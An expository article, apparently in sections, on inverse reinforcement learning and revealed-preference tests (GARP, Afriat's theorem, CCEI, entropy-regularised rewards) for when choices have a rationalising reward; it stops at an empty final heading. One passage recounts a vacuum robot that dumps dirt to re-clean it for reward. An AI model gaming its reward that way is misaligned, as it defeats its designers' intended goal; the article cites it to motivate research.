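# When observed choices have no rationalising reward in inverse reinforcement learning

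## What does it mean for a reward to explain choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows quite what reward to specify for clearing a table or driving considerately. Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead from examples of the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them.

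The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads from each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has a total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that a given policy was optimal and characterised all the rewards that would make it so.

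Economists came to much the same problem in a different way. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures and find that their mathematics is closely related. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy with no close precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, while engineers mostly want a reward for training a machine. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

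Sometimes a person can't demonstrate the behaviour at all, but can recognise it. For such cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums over the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

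P(first over second) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two options with equal total reward are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by one unit is chosen about 73% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference in reward matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. About an hour of answers to such comparisons was enough to teach behaviours like a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the prevalent way to learn a reward from comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits it to comparisons that a vision-language model makes of a simulated robot arm, and also uses a related model for ranked lists.

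Both methods have attracted people who worry about giving machines the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. If people misstate their objectives this easily, perhaps the machine should infer them, though without simply adopting them as its own. A robot that learns from your mornings that you want coffee should aim to get you coffee, not to have coffee itself. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a research programme for learning objectives this way, which assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. The most far-reaching version is ambitious value learning, which the forum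 post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that an AI maximising it could serve people's interests better than they do themselves.

A reward used only to help a machine copy a demonstrator can be wrong about the demonstrator's motives, so long as it improves the copying. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this use from trying to understand what someone wants, which requires the inferred reward to capture the person's real preferences as faithfully as possible. This second use would run into difficulty if no such reward existed for some people's choices.

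### From rewards to choices

An option is anything a person can choose, and a menu is the set of options on offer at one time. A choice function records which single option the person takes from each menu. People often choose differently from the same menu on different days. In that case, we record choice frequencies, the share of occasions on which the person takes each option from each menu.

A reward, which economists call a utility, is a number that a modeller assigns to an option, or to a state and action, and assumes the person seeks. It predicts choices only when combined with a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour. Skalse and Abate list the three that dominate the field. The simplest assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Under the second, Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,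 a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are therefore more likely, and a larger β makes mistakes rarer. Under the third, maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same exponential rule as Boltzmann rationality, applied to a choice between two clips.

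Modellers adjust these assumptions freely. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, because a tired rater can get even an obvious comparison wrong, and the unadjusted formula gives such errors a probability near zero.

A model family consists of the permitted rewards and the behavioural model. (Later families will combine several preferences within one person, and a rule for combining them will replace the behavioural model.) A member of the family rationalises the data if it produces exactly the observed choices or frequencies. Frequencies in a finite sample vary by chance, so the test for them is whether the member matches the underlying probabilities, and a small mismatch in a small sample is only weak evidence against it.

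"No reward explains these choices" therefore always means "no reward in this family, under this behavioural model, explains them". Statisticians call a family misspecified when it does not contain the process that produced the choices. If no member can rationalise the true frequencies, the family is certainly misspecified, but a misspecified family may still reproduce the data perfectly. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine discovering that the ordering that fits somebody's choices ranks the options in reverse order of that person's well-being. You would doubt that explanation even though the ordering fits the choices exactly.

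### Twenty-four choice functions

The smallest case in which a failure can occur has three options, a, b and c. Suppose the menus are all the sets of at least two options: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. A choice function picks one of two options from each pair and one of three from the full menu, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions.

In another family, the person has a single strict ordering of the options, without ties, and always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings. Each produces a different choice function, because the choices from pairs reveal the whole ordering. So 6 of the 24 choice functions have an explanation in this family, and 18 have none.

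The 18 choice functions that no ordering produces are of two kinds. The three choices from pairs can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and two of those are cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse. No ordering produces a cycle, whatever the person chooses from the full menu, so this accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 choice functions. In the other six cases the choices from pairs match an ordering, but the person may choose something other than its top option from the full menu. There are two ways to do that for each ordering, which accounts for the other 12.

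Kalai and colleagues discuss an example from Luce and Raiffa in 1957 that belongs with these 12. A customer in a restaurant chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it offers steak, chicken and frog's legs. Suppose he also chooses either of the first two over frog's legs when offered only a pair. An ordering with steak above chicken gives the wrong choice from the first menu, and an ordering with chicken above steak can't give steak as the choice from all three, so none of the six possible orderings fits his choices. The table compares his choices with those of the two orderings that come closest.

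| Menu | The customer takes | Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs | Chicken, then steak, then frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | Chicken | Steak (wrong) | Chicken |
| Steak, frog's legs | Steak | Steak | Steak |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| All three | Steak | Steak | Chicken (wrong) |

The diner's choices are reasonable. A kitchen that serves frog's legs may well know how to cook a steak, so he can learn something about the dishes from the longer menu. The model family can't explain his choices because it gives him a single ranking of dishes and leaves out his beliefs about the kitchen.

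The share of choice functions that no reward can explain grows quickly with the number of options. Four options have six pairs, four triples and one full menu, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions but only 24 strict orderings. A reward can therefore explain only one choice function in 864, compared with one in four with three options. These figures count logically possible choice functions. Real people may choose mostly in ways that a reward can explain, but it would take experiments to find out how often they do.

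### Existence, uniqueness and approximation

People often conflate three questions about the customer and a family of explanations. The existence question is whether any member of the family rationalises his choices. The uniqueness question is how many members do, if any. The approximation question is how close the best member comes to rationalising them.

No single ordering explains the diner's choices from all four menus. The best approximation matches three, but two orderings tie for it, and they disagree about whether he prefers steak to chicken. A program that broke the tie by an arbitrary rule would report a definite preference with 75% accuracy, and that figure would not show whether the mismatch was an occasional slip or part of a pattern that no ordering could match.

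Most work on inverse reinforcement learning concerns uniqueness. Ng and Russell named "degeneracy", the existence of a large set of rewards that fit, as a key issue, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the basic problem "notoriously ill-posed" because infinitely many rewards fit however many demonstrations one collects. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give several reasons why so many rewards fit. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so observing an optimal agent can never rule it out. Changing a reward's units or zero point doesn't affect behaviour, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Even rewards that differ in substance may be impossible to tell apart from behaviour in a single environment. For this last problem, Amin and Singh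 propose observing the same agent in several well-chosen environments, each of which eliminates some of the candidates.

All of this assumes that one of the candidate rewards is correct. In Skalse and Abate's statement of the standard problem, the observer sees a policy computed from an unknown reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax the requirement that demonstrators be optimal. For each demonstrator, they keep the rewards under which that person's total falls short of the best achievable by no more than a declared amount, and then they intersect the sets. But their guarantees assume that the data rule out none of the rewards they hope to recover. This assumption is reasonable for studying how fast the set of candidates shrinks, but under it they can't discover that none of the candidates describes the true chooser.

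Approximation can also hide whether any reward explains the choices. Rawat and Rust describe estimation in both literatures as a search for the reward whose implied behaviour best approximates the observed behaviour, by a measure such as likelihood. Christiano and colleagues likewise choose the reward that minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the answers people actually gave. Such a search returns a reward whether or not any reward is right. Christiano and colleagues do state the existence condition, which is that a reward generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever its total reward is higher. This condition held by construction in some of their experiments, where a program answered the queries by consulting the task's real reward, but it was a hypothesis when human contractors answered them.

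Two arguments that a suitable reward exists start from behaviour already judged to be good. Leike and colleagues reason that if any behaviour avoids the failures they worry about, then some reward makes that behaviour optimal. A reply in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly suggests ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and finding a utility function for which it is optimal. Both arguments may well be sound, but the customer's dinners are a record of what he did, and a reward for ideal conduct need not reproduce them. Someone who hopes to learn the ideal from the record still needs a family that connects the two.

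A narrow family can fail to rationalise the choices of a perfectly sensible person. The obvious response is to widen the family, which is easy in the customer's case. Kalai and colleagues give him two orderings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. If any one of the three options may take the role of the frog's legs, this wider family covers 18 of the 24 choice functions. In the other 6, the choices from pairs form an ordering, but the person takes the worst option from the full menu. If either ordering may govern any menu, all 24 fit. A family that can rationalise every possible data set of a given kind is called a universal family. Its success on the customer's dinners is no evidence that he has two orderings, because it would have succeeded whatever he ate.

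## When can one utility function explain the choices?

We can tell whether some ordering fits a person's choices by checking whether removing an option they didn't choose from a menu ever changes their choice. If it never does, the choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A customer who orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu, but chicken when they aren't, violates IIA. So does anyone whose choices from pairs form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Whichever option they choose from all three, they choose one of the others over it in a pair, so removing the third option changes their choice.

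If we know what someone chooses from every finite menu, IIA is necessary and sufficient for a single strict ordering to explain the choices. It is necessary because the highest-ranked option on a menu stays the highest-ranked when we remove other options. To see that it is sufficient, rank x above y if the person takes x from the pair {x, y}. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z. The choice from {x, y, z} can't be y, because removing z would leave y as the choice from {x, y}, where the person took x. It can't be z, because removing x would leave z as the choice from {y, z}, where the person took y. So it must be x, and removing y then shows that x ranks above z. The ranking therefore has no cycles.

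The ranking from two-option menus also matches the person's choice on every larger menu. If the person takes x from some menu, then by IIA they would still take x if the menu contained only x and any one of the other options. So x ranks above every other option on the menu. With finitely many options, any assignment of numbers that gives higher-ranked options higher numbers works as a utility function.

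### When some menus are missing

In 1959, Kenneth Arrow studied the case where a choice is observed from every possible menu. Nishimura, Ok and Quah point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2013) that a laboratory experiment can sometimes record all these choices, but that ten options already make 1,013 menus of two or more, and that most records are incomplete.

Suppose we have seen a diner choose from only three menus, taking steak over chicken, chicken over fish, and fish over steak. None of these menus contains another, so IIA places no restriction on his choices. The weak axiom of revealed preference is a little more general. It requires that someone who takes x from a menu that includes y never takes y from a menu that includes x. The two conditions are equivalent when the record covers every menu. The diner's choices also satisfy the weak axiom, because he met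 each pair only once. Yet they form a cycle, so no ordering fits them.

The strong axiom closes this gap by forbidding cycles of any length. If a record of choices among finitely many options has no cycle, there must be some option that the person never rejected. Put it at the top of a list, cross it off the record, and look for an option that the person never rejected in favour of any of those that remain. Repeating this produces an ordering in which every chosen option ranks above everything the person passed over. (For infinitely many options, a result called Szpilrajn's theorem does the same job.)

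All of this assumes that the person is never indifferent. A person who is indifferent between all the options might choose anything. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) therefore observes that total indifference rationalises every possible record of choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, a constant reward likewise rationalises any behaviour. Before we can ask whether a utility function explains someone's choices, we need a reason to exclude constant functions.

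Suppose that the record lists every option the person would have accepted from each menu, so we can treat everything else on the menu as strictly worse. In 1966, Marcel Richter proved that, for any collection of menus, a ranking with ties reproduces such a record exactly if and only if the record satisfies the congruence axiom. The axiom applies when a chain of options leads from x to y and the person accepts each option from a menu that includes the next. If the person accepts y from a menu that includes x, congruence requires that they accept x from that menu as well. We rarely see everything a person would have accepted, however, since a shopper, for example, leaves with only one basket.

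### Purchases under a budget

Sydney Afriat's 1967 solution was to assume that people prefer more of any good to less. Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods x when another bundle y would have cost less. The shopper could have bought y and spent the change on a little extra, which would have been better than y alone, so x must be strictly better than y. *GARP for Kids* applies this step to small numbers. A person who passes up four of one good and two of another must also prefer what they took to three of the first and two of the second, even if nobody offered them that bundle.

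At purchase i, the shopper faces prices pᵢ and buys bundle xᵢ, which costs pᵢ·xᵢ. Bundle xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, so the shopper could have afforded xⱼ instead. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ at those prices. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of direct preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xⱼ is never directly and strictly preferred to xᵢ. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP permits ties.

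Two purchases are enough to violate it. The table gives the costs for a shopper who always buys more of whichever drink is dearer.

| Prices | One coffee and two teas | Two coffees and one tea |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee €1, tea €2 | €5 (bought) | €4 |
| Coffee €2, tea €1 | €4 | €5 (bought) |

The shopper buys each bundle for €5 when the other would have cost €4. No increasing utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank one coffee and two teas both strictly above and strictly below two coffees and one tea. The shopper may have a good reason, such as taking a high price as a sign of quality, but a utility function that depends only on the drinks can't represent it.

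Afriat's theorem gives a complete test for any finite number of purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out as a list of equivalent statements. Some increasing utility function rationalises the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP, and also if and only if there are numbers uᵢ and λᵢ > 0 such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

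uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of the bundle in purchase i, and λᵢ is roughly what an extra euro was worth to the shopper at the time. Under the inequality, another bundle can be better by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost. In each of the two drinks purchases, the other bundle would have cost €1 less, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if both are positive. If we allowed the λs to be zero, equal utilities would satisfy the inequalities for any purchases, which is the constant utility function again.

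When the numbers do exist, they yield an explicit utility function,

U(x) = the smallest of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) over all the purchases i.

Any bundle x that the shopper could have afforded at purchase i costs no more than xᵢ, so U(x) is at most uᵢ. Afriat's inequalities guarantee that U(xᵢ) is exactly uᵢ, so the shopper bought the best affordable bundle under U every time.

The hard part of the theorem is showing that GARP guarantees that the numbers exist. Krishnamurthy proves this by induction for records in which no two bundles cost the same at the prices of either purchase. If the record satisfies GARP, then at some purchase the shopper couldn't have afforded any of the other chosen bundles. Otherwise, we could go from each purchase to another chosen bundle that was affordable at the time, and we would eventually return to an earlier purchase, forming a cycle that GARP forbids. We can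 then solve the inequalities for the remaining purchases and give this one a low enough utility and a large enough λ to satisfy the inequalities that involve it.

The function U is continuous and concave, which means roughly that additional units are worth less and less. So if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a continuous and concave one does too, and no finite set of purchases could refute those two properties. Nishimura and colleagues extend Afriat's approach beyond shopping to any menus where everyone would agree that some options are better than others, such as a choice between two lotteries where one offers a better chance of every prize. They need some of these agreed comparisons to rule out total indifference.

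### Measuring a near miss

A single careless purchase can make a record violate GARP, so economists usually report how badly the record violates it. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It reduces each budget to a fraction e of what the shopper actually spent, and counts a bundle as passed over only if the reduced budget would have covered it. The CCEI is the largest e for which the record satisfies GARP under this rule. Afriat proved in 1973 that satisfying this relaxed GARP is equivalent to a weaker kind of rationalisation, in which each purchase only has to be at least as good as the bundles that the reduced budget could buy (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026).

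In the example, e = 0.8 shrinks each budget from €5 to €4. That is exactly enough to buy the other bundle, so neither bundle is strictly better than the other and the contradiction disappears. Any larger e brings it back, so the CCEI is 0.8. Suppose the shopper's utility is the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas. Both bundles then have a utility of 2. The shopper could have reached 2 with €4, and €5 would have bought a utility of 3.125 if the café sold fractions of a cup. On this reading, the shopper wasted 20% of the money. The actual waste may be smaller, because 1 − CCEI is only an upper bound.

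Choi, Kariv and colleagues point out in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that one large violation can lower the index a lot, while many small ones may hardly affect it. They also report the Houtman–Maks index, the largest number of observations that a single utility function can explain. Subtracting it from the total gives the fewest observations one would have to delete to make the rest consistent. The index is one out of two for the drinks and three out of four for the customer in the restaurant.

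The Houtman–Maks index doesn't need a budget. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) adopts it for this reason, since people in its model have an ideal point instead of always wanting more, and there is no obvious way to shrink the menus. The index would have the same advantage for comparisons between video clips. But it treats all mistakes alike, so it may discard an observation that a tiny change in the budget would have reconciled with the others.

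### How often people pass

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each subject completed 25 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a random straight line, and the subject chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The line acted as a budget, since moving along it traded blue points for red ones at a fixed rate. Each account was equally likely to pay out. One round, picked at random, counted for real money, at four points to the euro. The lines varied widely and crossed often, which gave subjects many chances to contradict themselves.

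Choi and colleagues found that 269 subjects (22.8%) never violated GARP. Another 265 violated it but had a CCEI above 0.95, a threshold suggested by the economist Hal Varian that has no deeper justification. The mean CCEI was 0.881, so the average subject may have wasted up to 12% of the available earnings. On average, a single utility function could explain 22.4 of each subject's 25 rounds.

To see how someone with no preferences would score, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who picked points on the lines at random. All of them violated GARP, and their mean CCEI was 0.659. More than half of the real subjects had a CCEI above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. The real subjects clearly weren't choosing at random, even though most of them failed the exact test.

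A test can only have this kind of power if the budgets cross. If a shopper's income rises so fast that each year's budget contains everything in the last one, the shopper could never have afforded a later bundle earlier, so no pattern of purchases could violate GARP. On such data, increasing utility functions are a universal family, and passing the test is no evidence for them. In an earlier draft, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) give this as a reason for running an experiment, since changes in real prices and incomes seldom make budgets cross.

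A subject in the experiment who puts everything in the blue account every time satisfies GARP, because those choices maximise the number of blue points. This is an odd way to pass, since the accounts are equally likely to pay out and there is no reason to favour blue when red points are cheaper. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each subject's choices, with the colours swapped. Someone who cares only about money and the chances of getting it should be just as consistent on the doubled record. Buying more of the more expensive account now produces the same contradiction as in the table of drinks. Only 24 subjects (2.0%) had no violations on the doubled record, and the mean CCEI fell to 0.733. Part of the drop comes from the larger number of comparisons, which can create new violations even for people who always favour the cheaper account. About a fifth of the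 subjects maximise some utility function exactly but fail this stricter test.

The evidence is mixed on whether consistency is a trait that people carry from one setting to another. Choi and colleagues found that a CCEI one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after they accounted for income and other characteristics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found less support for such a trait in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China for an experiment with 22 budget choices, and compared the results with two years of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases.

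| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| No violation of GARP | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Random choosers with a CCEI above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Better than the person's own shuffled choices | 77% | 23% |

The mean scores are almost identical, but people's scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket. The last row of the table comes from a stricter comparison. Chen and colleagues made 10,000 shuffled records for each person by keeping the person's budgets and shuffling the shares spent on each good. They counted the person as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records had a higher CCEI than the real one. Most people passed in the experiment, and most failed in the supermarket. Failing doesn't prove that a shopper chose at random, because shuffling makes little difference to the record of someone who spends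 nearly the same share on meat every month. So a CCEI near 0.95 can be strong evidence of a stable utility function in one dataset and weak evidence in another.

### A learner that can answer "none"

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that some tasks don't correspond to maximising any reward. They still assume, as the field generally does, that their expert is maximising one.

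Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*. Their demonstrator is an enemy radar, and they want to know whether it adapts its behaviour to maximise a utility function or merely follows a routine. They try to recover a utility function only if one exists.

Afriat's test needs prices and bundles, which radars don't obviously have. Krishnamurthy supplies them for a radar that divides its time between several drones under the observer's control. The price of tracking a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict its movements, and the observer can change that price by making the drone manoeuvre. The bundle is the share of time that the radar spends on each drone. The budget caps the average precision across all the drones, so a drone that is hard to predict has a low price, and the radar can spend more time on it.

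After several rounds, the observer checks whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution, which is a routine linear programming problem with two unknowns per round. If they have no solution, no increasing utility function of the tracking times explains what the radar did under those budgets. If they have one, they describe a set of utility functions. Krishnamurthy argues against reducing this set to a single best-fitting estimate, since any increasing transformation of a utility function produces the same choices. To predict the radar's next response, the observer can instead list every response that would keep the record consistent with GARP.

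The observer can also choose the budgets, much as Choi and colleagues did with their random budget lines. Standard inverse reinforcement learning works with whatever demonstrations are available, but here the drones can manoeuvre in ways designed to detect a radar that isn't maximising any utility function.

A radar can fail the test even if it has a utility function. If the observer measures its responses imperfectly, a violation might come from measurement error. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore replace the exact test with a statistical one that allows for noise, and choose the manoeuvres to reduce the test's errors. The radar's designers may also try to hide its goal. Krishnamurthy shows how they could sacrifice a little performance so that the radar's responses only barely satisfy the inequalities, which makes the utility function harder to recover. If they sacrificed more, they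 could presumably make the radar fail the test, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it had no goal.

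## When does sequential behaviour have a rationalising reward?

Afriat's test can detect an inconsistent shopper because the same bundles are affordable under different budgets, so one purchase can contradict another. When a learner watches someone act over time, the choices often don't overlap in this way. For example, suppose a commuter travels to the office each morning and home each evening, by bus or by train. The commuter chooses between bus and train on each trip, but never between a morning bus and an evening one. The morning choices therefore can't contradict the evening choices unless we assume something that connects the two.

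We can describe the commute as a Markov decision process with two states (home and office) and two actions (bus and train), where either vehicle always takes the commuter to the other place. "Markov" means that the reward r(s, a) and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state s and action a. We write π(a|s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, and γ is again the discount factor. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the commuter has four: bus both ways, train both ways, bus to the office and train home, and train to the office and bus home.

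### Rewards that fit any policy

If we assume exact maximisation, a rationalising reward is easy to find. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention two that always work. One is a constant reward. The other gives 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other action. The observed policy then receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and departing from it in any state lowers the total from that state. So the observed policy is the only one that is optimal from every state. This works for any deterministic policy in any environment, so every such policy would still have a rationalising reward if we excluded constant rewards.

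People rarely make the same choice every time. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings. An exact maximiser would mix the two options only if they were equally good, and then any other split would be just as good, so a reward could be consistent with the 80/20 split without predicting it. Rawat and Rust describe this as a statistical degeneracy in the exact model, since people in the same observed state typically make different choices.

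The usual remedy in inverse reinforcement learning is the maximal causal entropy model, which treats the commuter as an entropy-regularised agent. The agent's bonus for random behaviour in each state is λ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Let V(s) be the best expected total from state s, including the bonuses. The optimal policy satisfies

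λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

so the agent favours actions with a high immediate reward or a good next state. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Cao and colleagues prove that this formula fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and that we can choose V however we like. To see why, note that the true value of each state must satisfy

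V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)])/λ),

where the sum is over actions. Substituting the formula for r turns each term into π(a|s) exp(V(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the equation holds. Because γ is less than 1, no other V satisfies it for that reward, so the V we chose really is the agent's value function.

The table applies the formula to a commuter who takes the bus on 80% of mornings and 50% of evenings, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

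| Trip | How often | Reward if V = 0 in both states | Reward if V = 0 at home and 10 at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning bus | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Morning train | 20% | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Evening bus | 50% | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Evening train | 50% | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The first reward is the logarithm of the policy, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. Under the second, the commuter dreads the journey to work and loves the journey home. Both rewards produce the same choices. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, the values of V.

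The formula fails only if the commuter never takes some action, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But no finite record could establish that a probability is exactly zero. If the commuter takes the train one morning in a thousand and the bus on the rest, the formula gives the train a reward only about 6.9 lower than the bus. Entropy-regularised agents with unrestricted rewards are therefore a universal family for policies that give every action a positive probability.

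A Boltzmann-rational model can also fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. We can choose values Q(s, a) that give the observed odds, and set r(s, a) to Q(s, a) minus the discounted expectation of the highest Q in the next state. So a model of either kind can fail to fit positive choice frequencies only if it restricts the reward or requires the same reward to explain more than one policy.

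### Rewards that depend only on the state

A common restriction is to let rewards depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell did in their original analysis. The simplest case where no such reward fits the behaviour has one state and two actions that both return to it, such as a daily choice between tea and coffee that changes nothing about the next day. Suppose someone takes tea 80% of the time. A state-only reward gives both drinks the same reward and the same future, so an entropy-regularised agent would choose each half the time, whatever the reward. A reward that depends on the action can fit the 80/20 split by making tea's reward higher than coffee's by log 4, or about 1.39.

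More generally, if we apply the formula to two actions a and b in the same state and subtract, a state-only reward drops out:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ (E[V(s′)|s, a] − E[V(s′)|s, b]).

If the reward depends only on the state, the odds between two actions can depend only on where they lead. Such a reward therefore predicts that two actions are equally likely whenever they lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

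Behaviour can also lack a state-only reward when actions lead to different places. A night guard at one of two doors can stay or walk to the other. Under a state-only reward, if the guard usually leaves the first door, the second must be the better place to be, so the guard should usually stay there. The log-odds of leaving the two doors must add up to zero, so a guard who leaves the first door 80% of the time must leave the second 20% of the time. No state-only reward can explain a guard who leaves both doors 80% of the time.

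Exact maximisation gives nearly the same result. Amin and Singh restate Ng and Russell's test for a deterministic policy. Let R be the list of state rewards, let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and let P_a hold the probabilities if the agent always took action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

(I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's expected total discounted reward from each state. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead to states at least as good, on average, as those any other action leads to. For a guard who always walks to the other door, each door must be at least as good as the other, so only a constant reward satisfies the inequality.

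Counting parameters shows that these failures are typical. A state-only reward over n states has n parameters, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change behaviour, so at most n − 1 degrees of freedom matter. A noisy policy with k actions in each state has n(k − 1) free parameters, which is already n with two actions. The policies that some state-only reward fits therefore form a lower-dimensional subset of all noisy policies, like a curve in a plane, and a policy picked at random will almost certainly fall outside it.

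Some applications give a good reason to accept this restriction. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 method by Fu and colleagues that tries to learn a reward that will still work in a new environment. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with an earlier imitation method failed completely, while one with a reward from the new method learned to crawl. But the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward (up to a constant) only if that reward depends on the state alone and transitions are deterministic. Rawat and Rust object that these conditions rarely hold in economics, where people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up.

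### Rewards built from fixed features

Another common restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of features that the modeller chooses in advance:

r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a).

For the commuter, the features might be travel time and price. The learner can adjust only the d weights. If d is less than n(k − 1), there are more independent choice frequencies than weights, so no set of weights fits most policies. Rolland and colleagues point out that using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify. Using fewer features also leaves more policies unexplained.

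Suppose the train takes 30 minutes and the bus 50, in the morning and in the evening, and travel time is the only feature. Both vehicles go to the same place, so only the immediate reward matters, and the odds between them must be the same at both times of day. No reward based on travel time alone can rationalise the choices of a commuter who takes the train on 80% of mornings but only 20% of evenings. Adding price as a second feature gives us two weights for two observed frequencies, but it doesn't help if each vehicle's fare is also the same morning and evening. Having as many weights as frequencies doesn't guarantee a fit, because the features must also distinguish the situations in which the person behaves differently.

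The most common method for this family can hide the failure. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, finds weights at which the model's expected discounted total of each feature equals the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust explain that this is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the observed choices most likely. With γ close to 1, the commuter's total travel time is almost the same as if half the trips were by train. A weight close to zero reproduces that total, which would suggest that the commuter hardly cares about travel time, but the resulting model predicts both the morning and the evening choices incorrectly.

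Such models can still predict well. Ziebart and colleagues used one to model taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing. This is good evidence that the features capture much of what drivers care about, though it doesn't show that any set of weights reproduces the drivers' choice frequencies exactly.

### One reward for two environments

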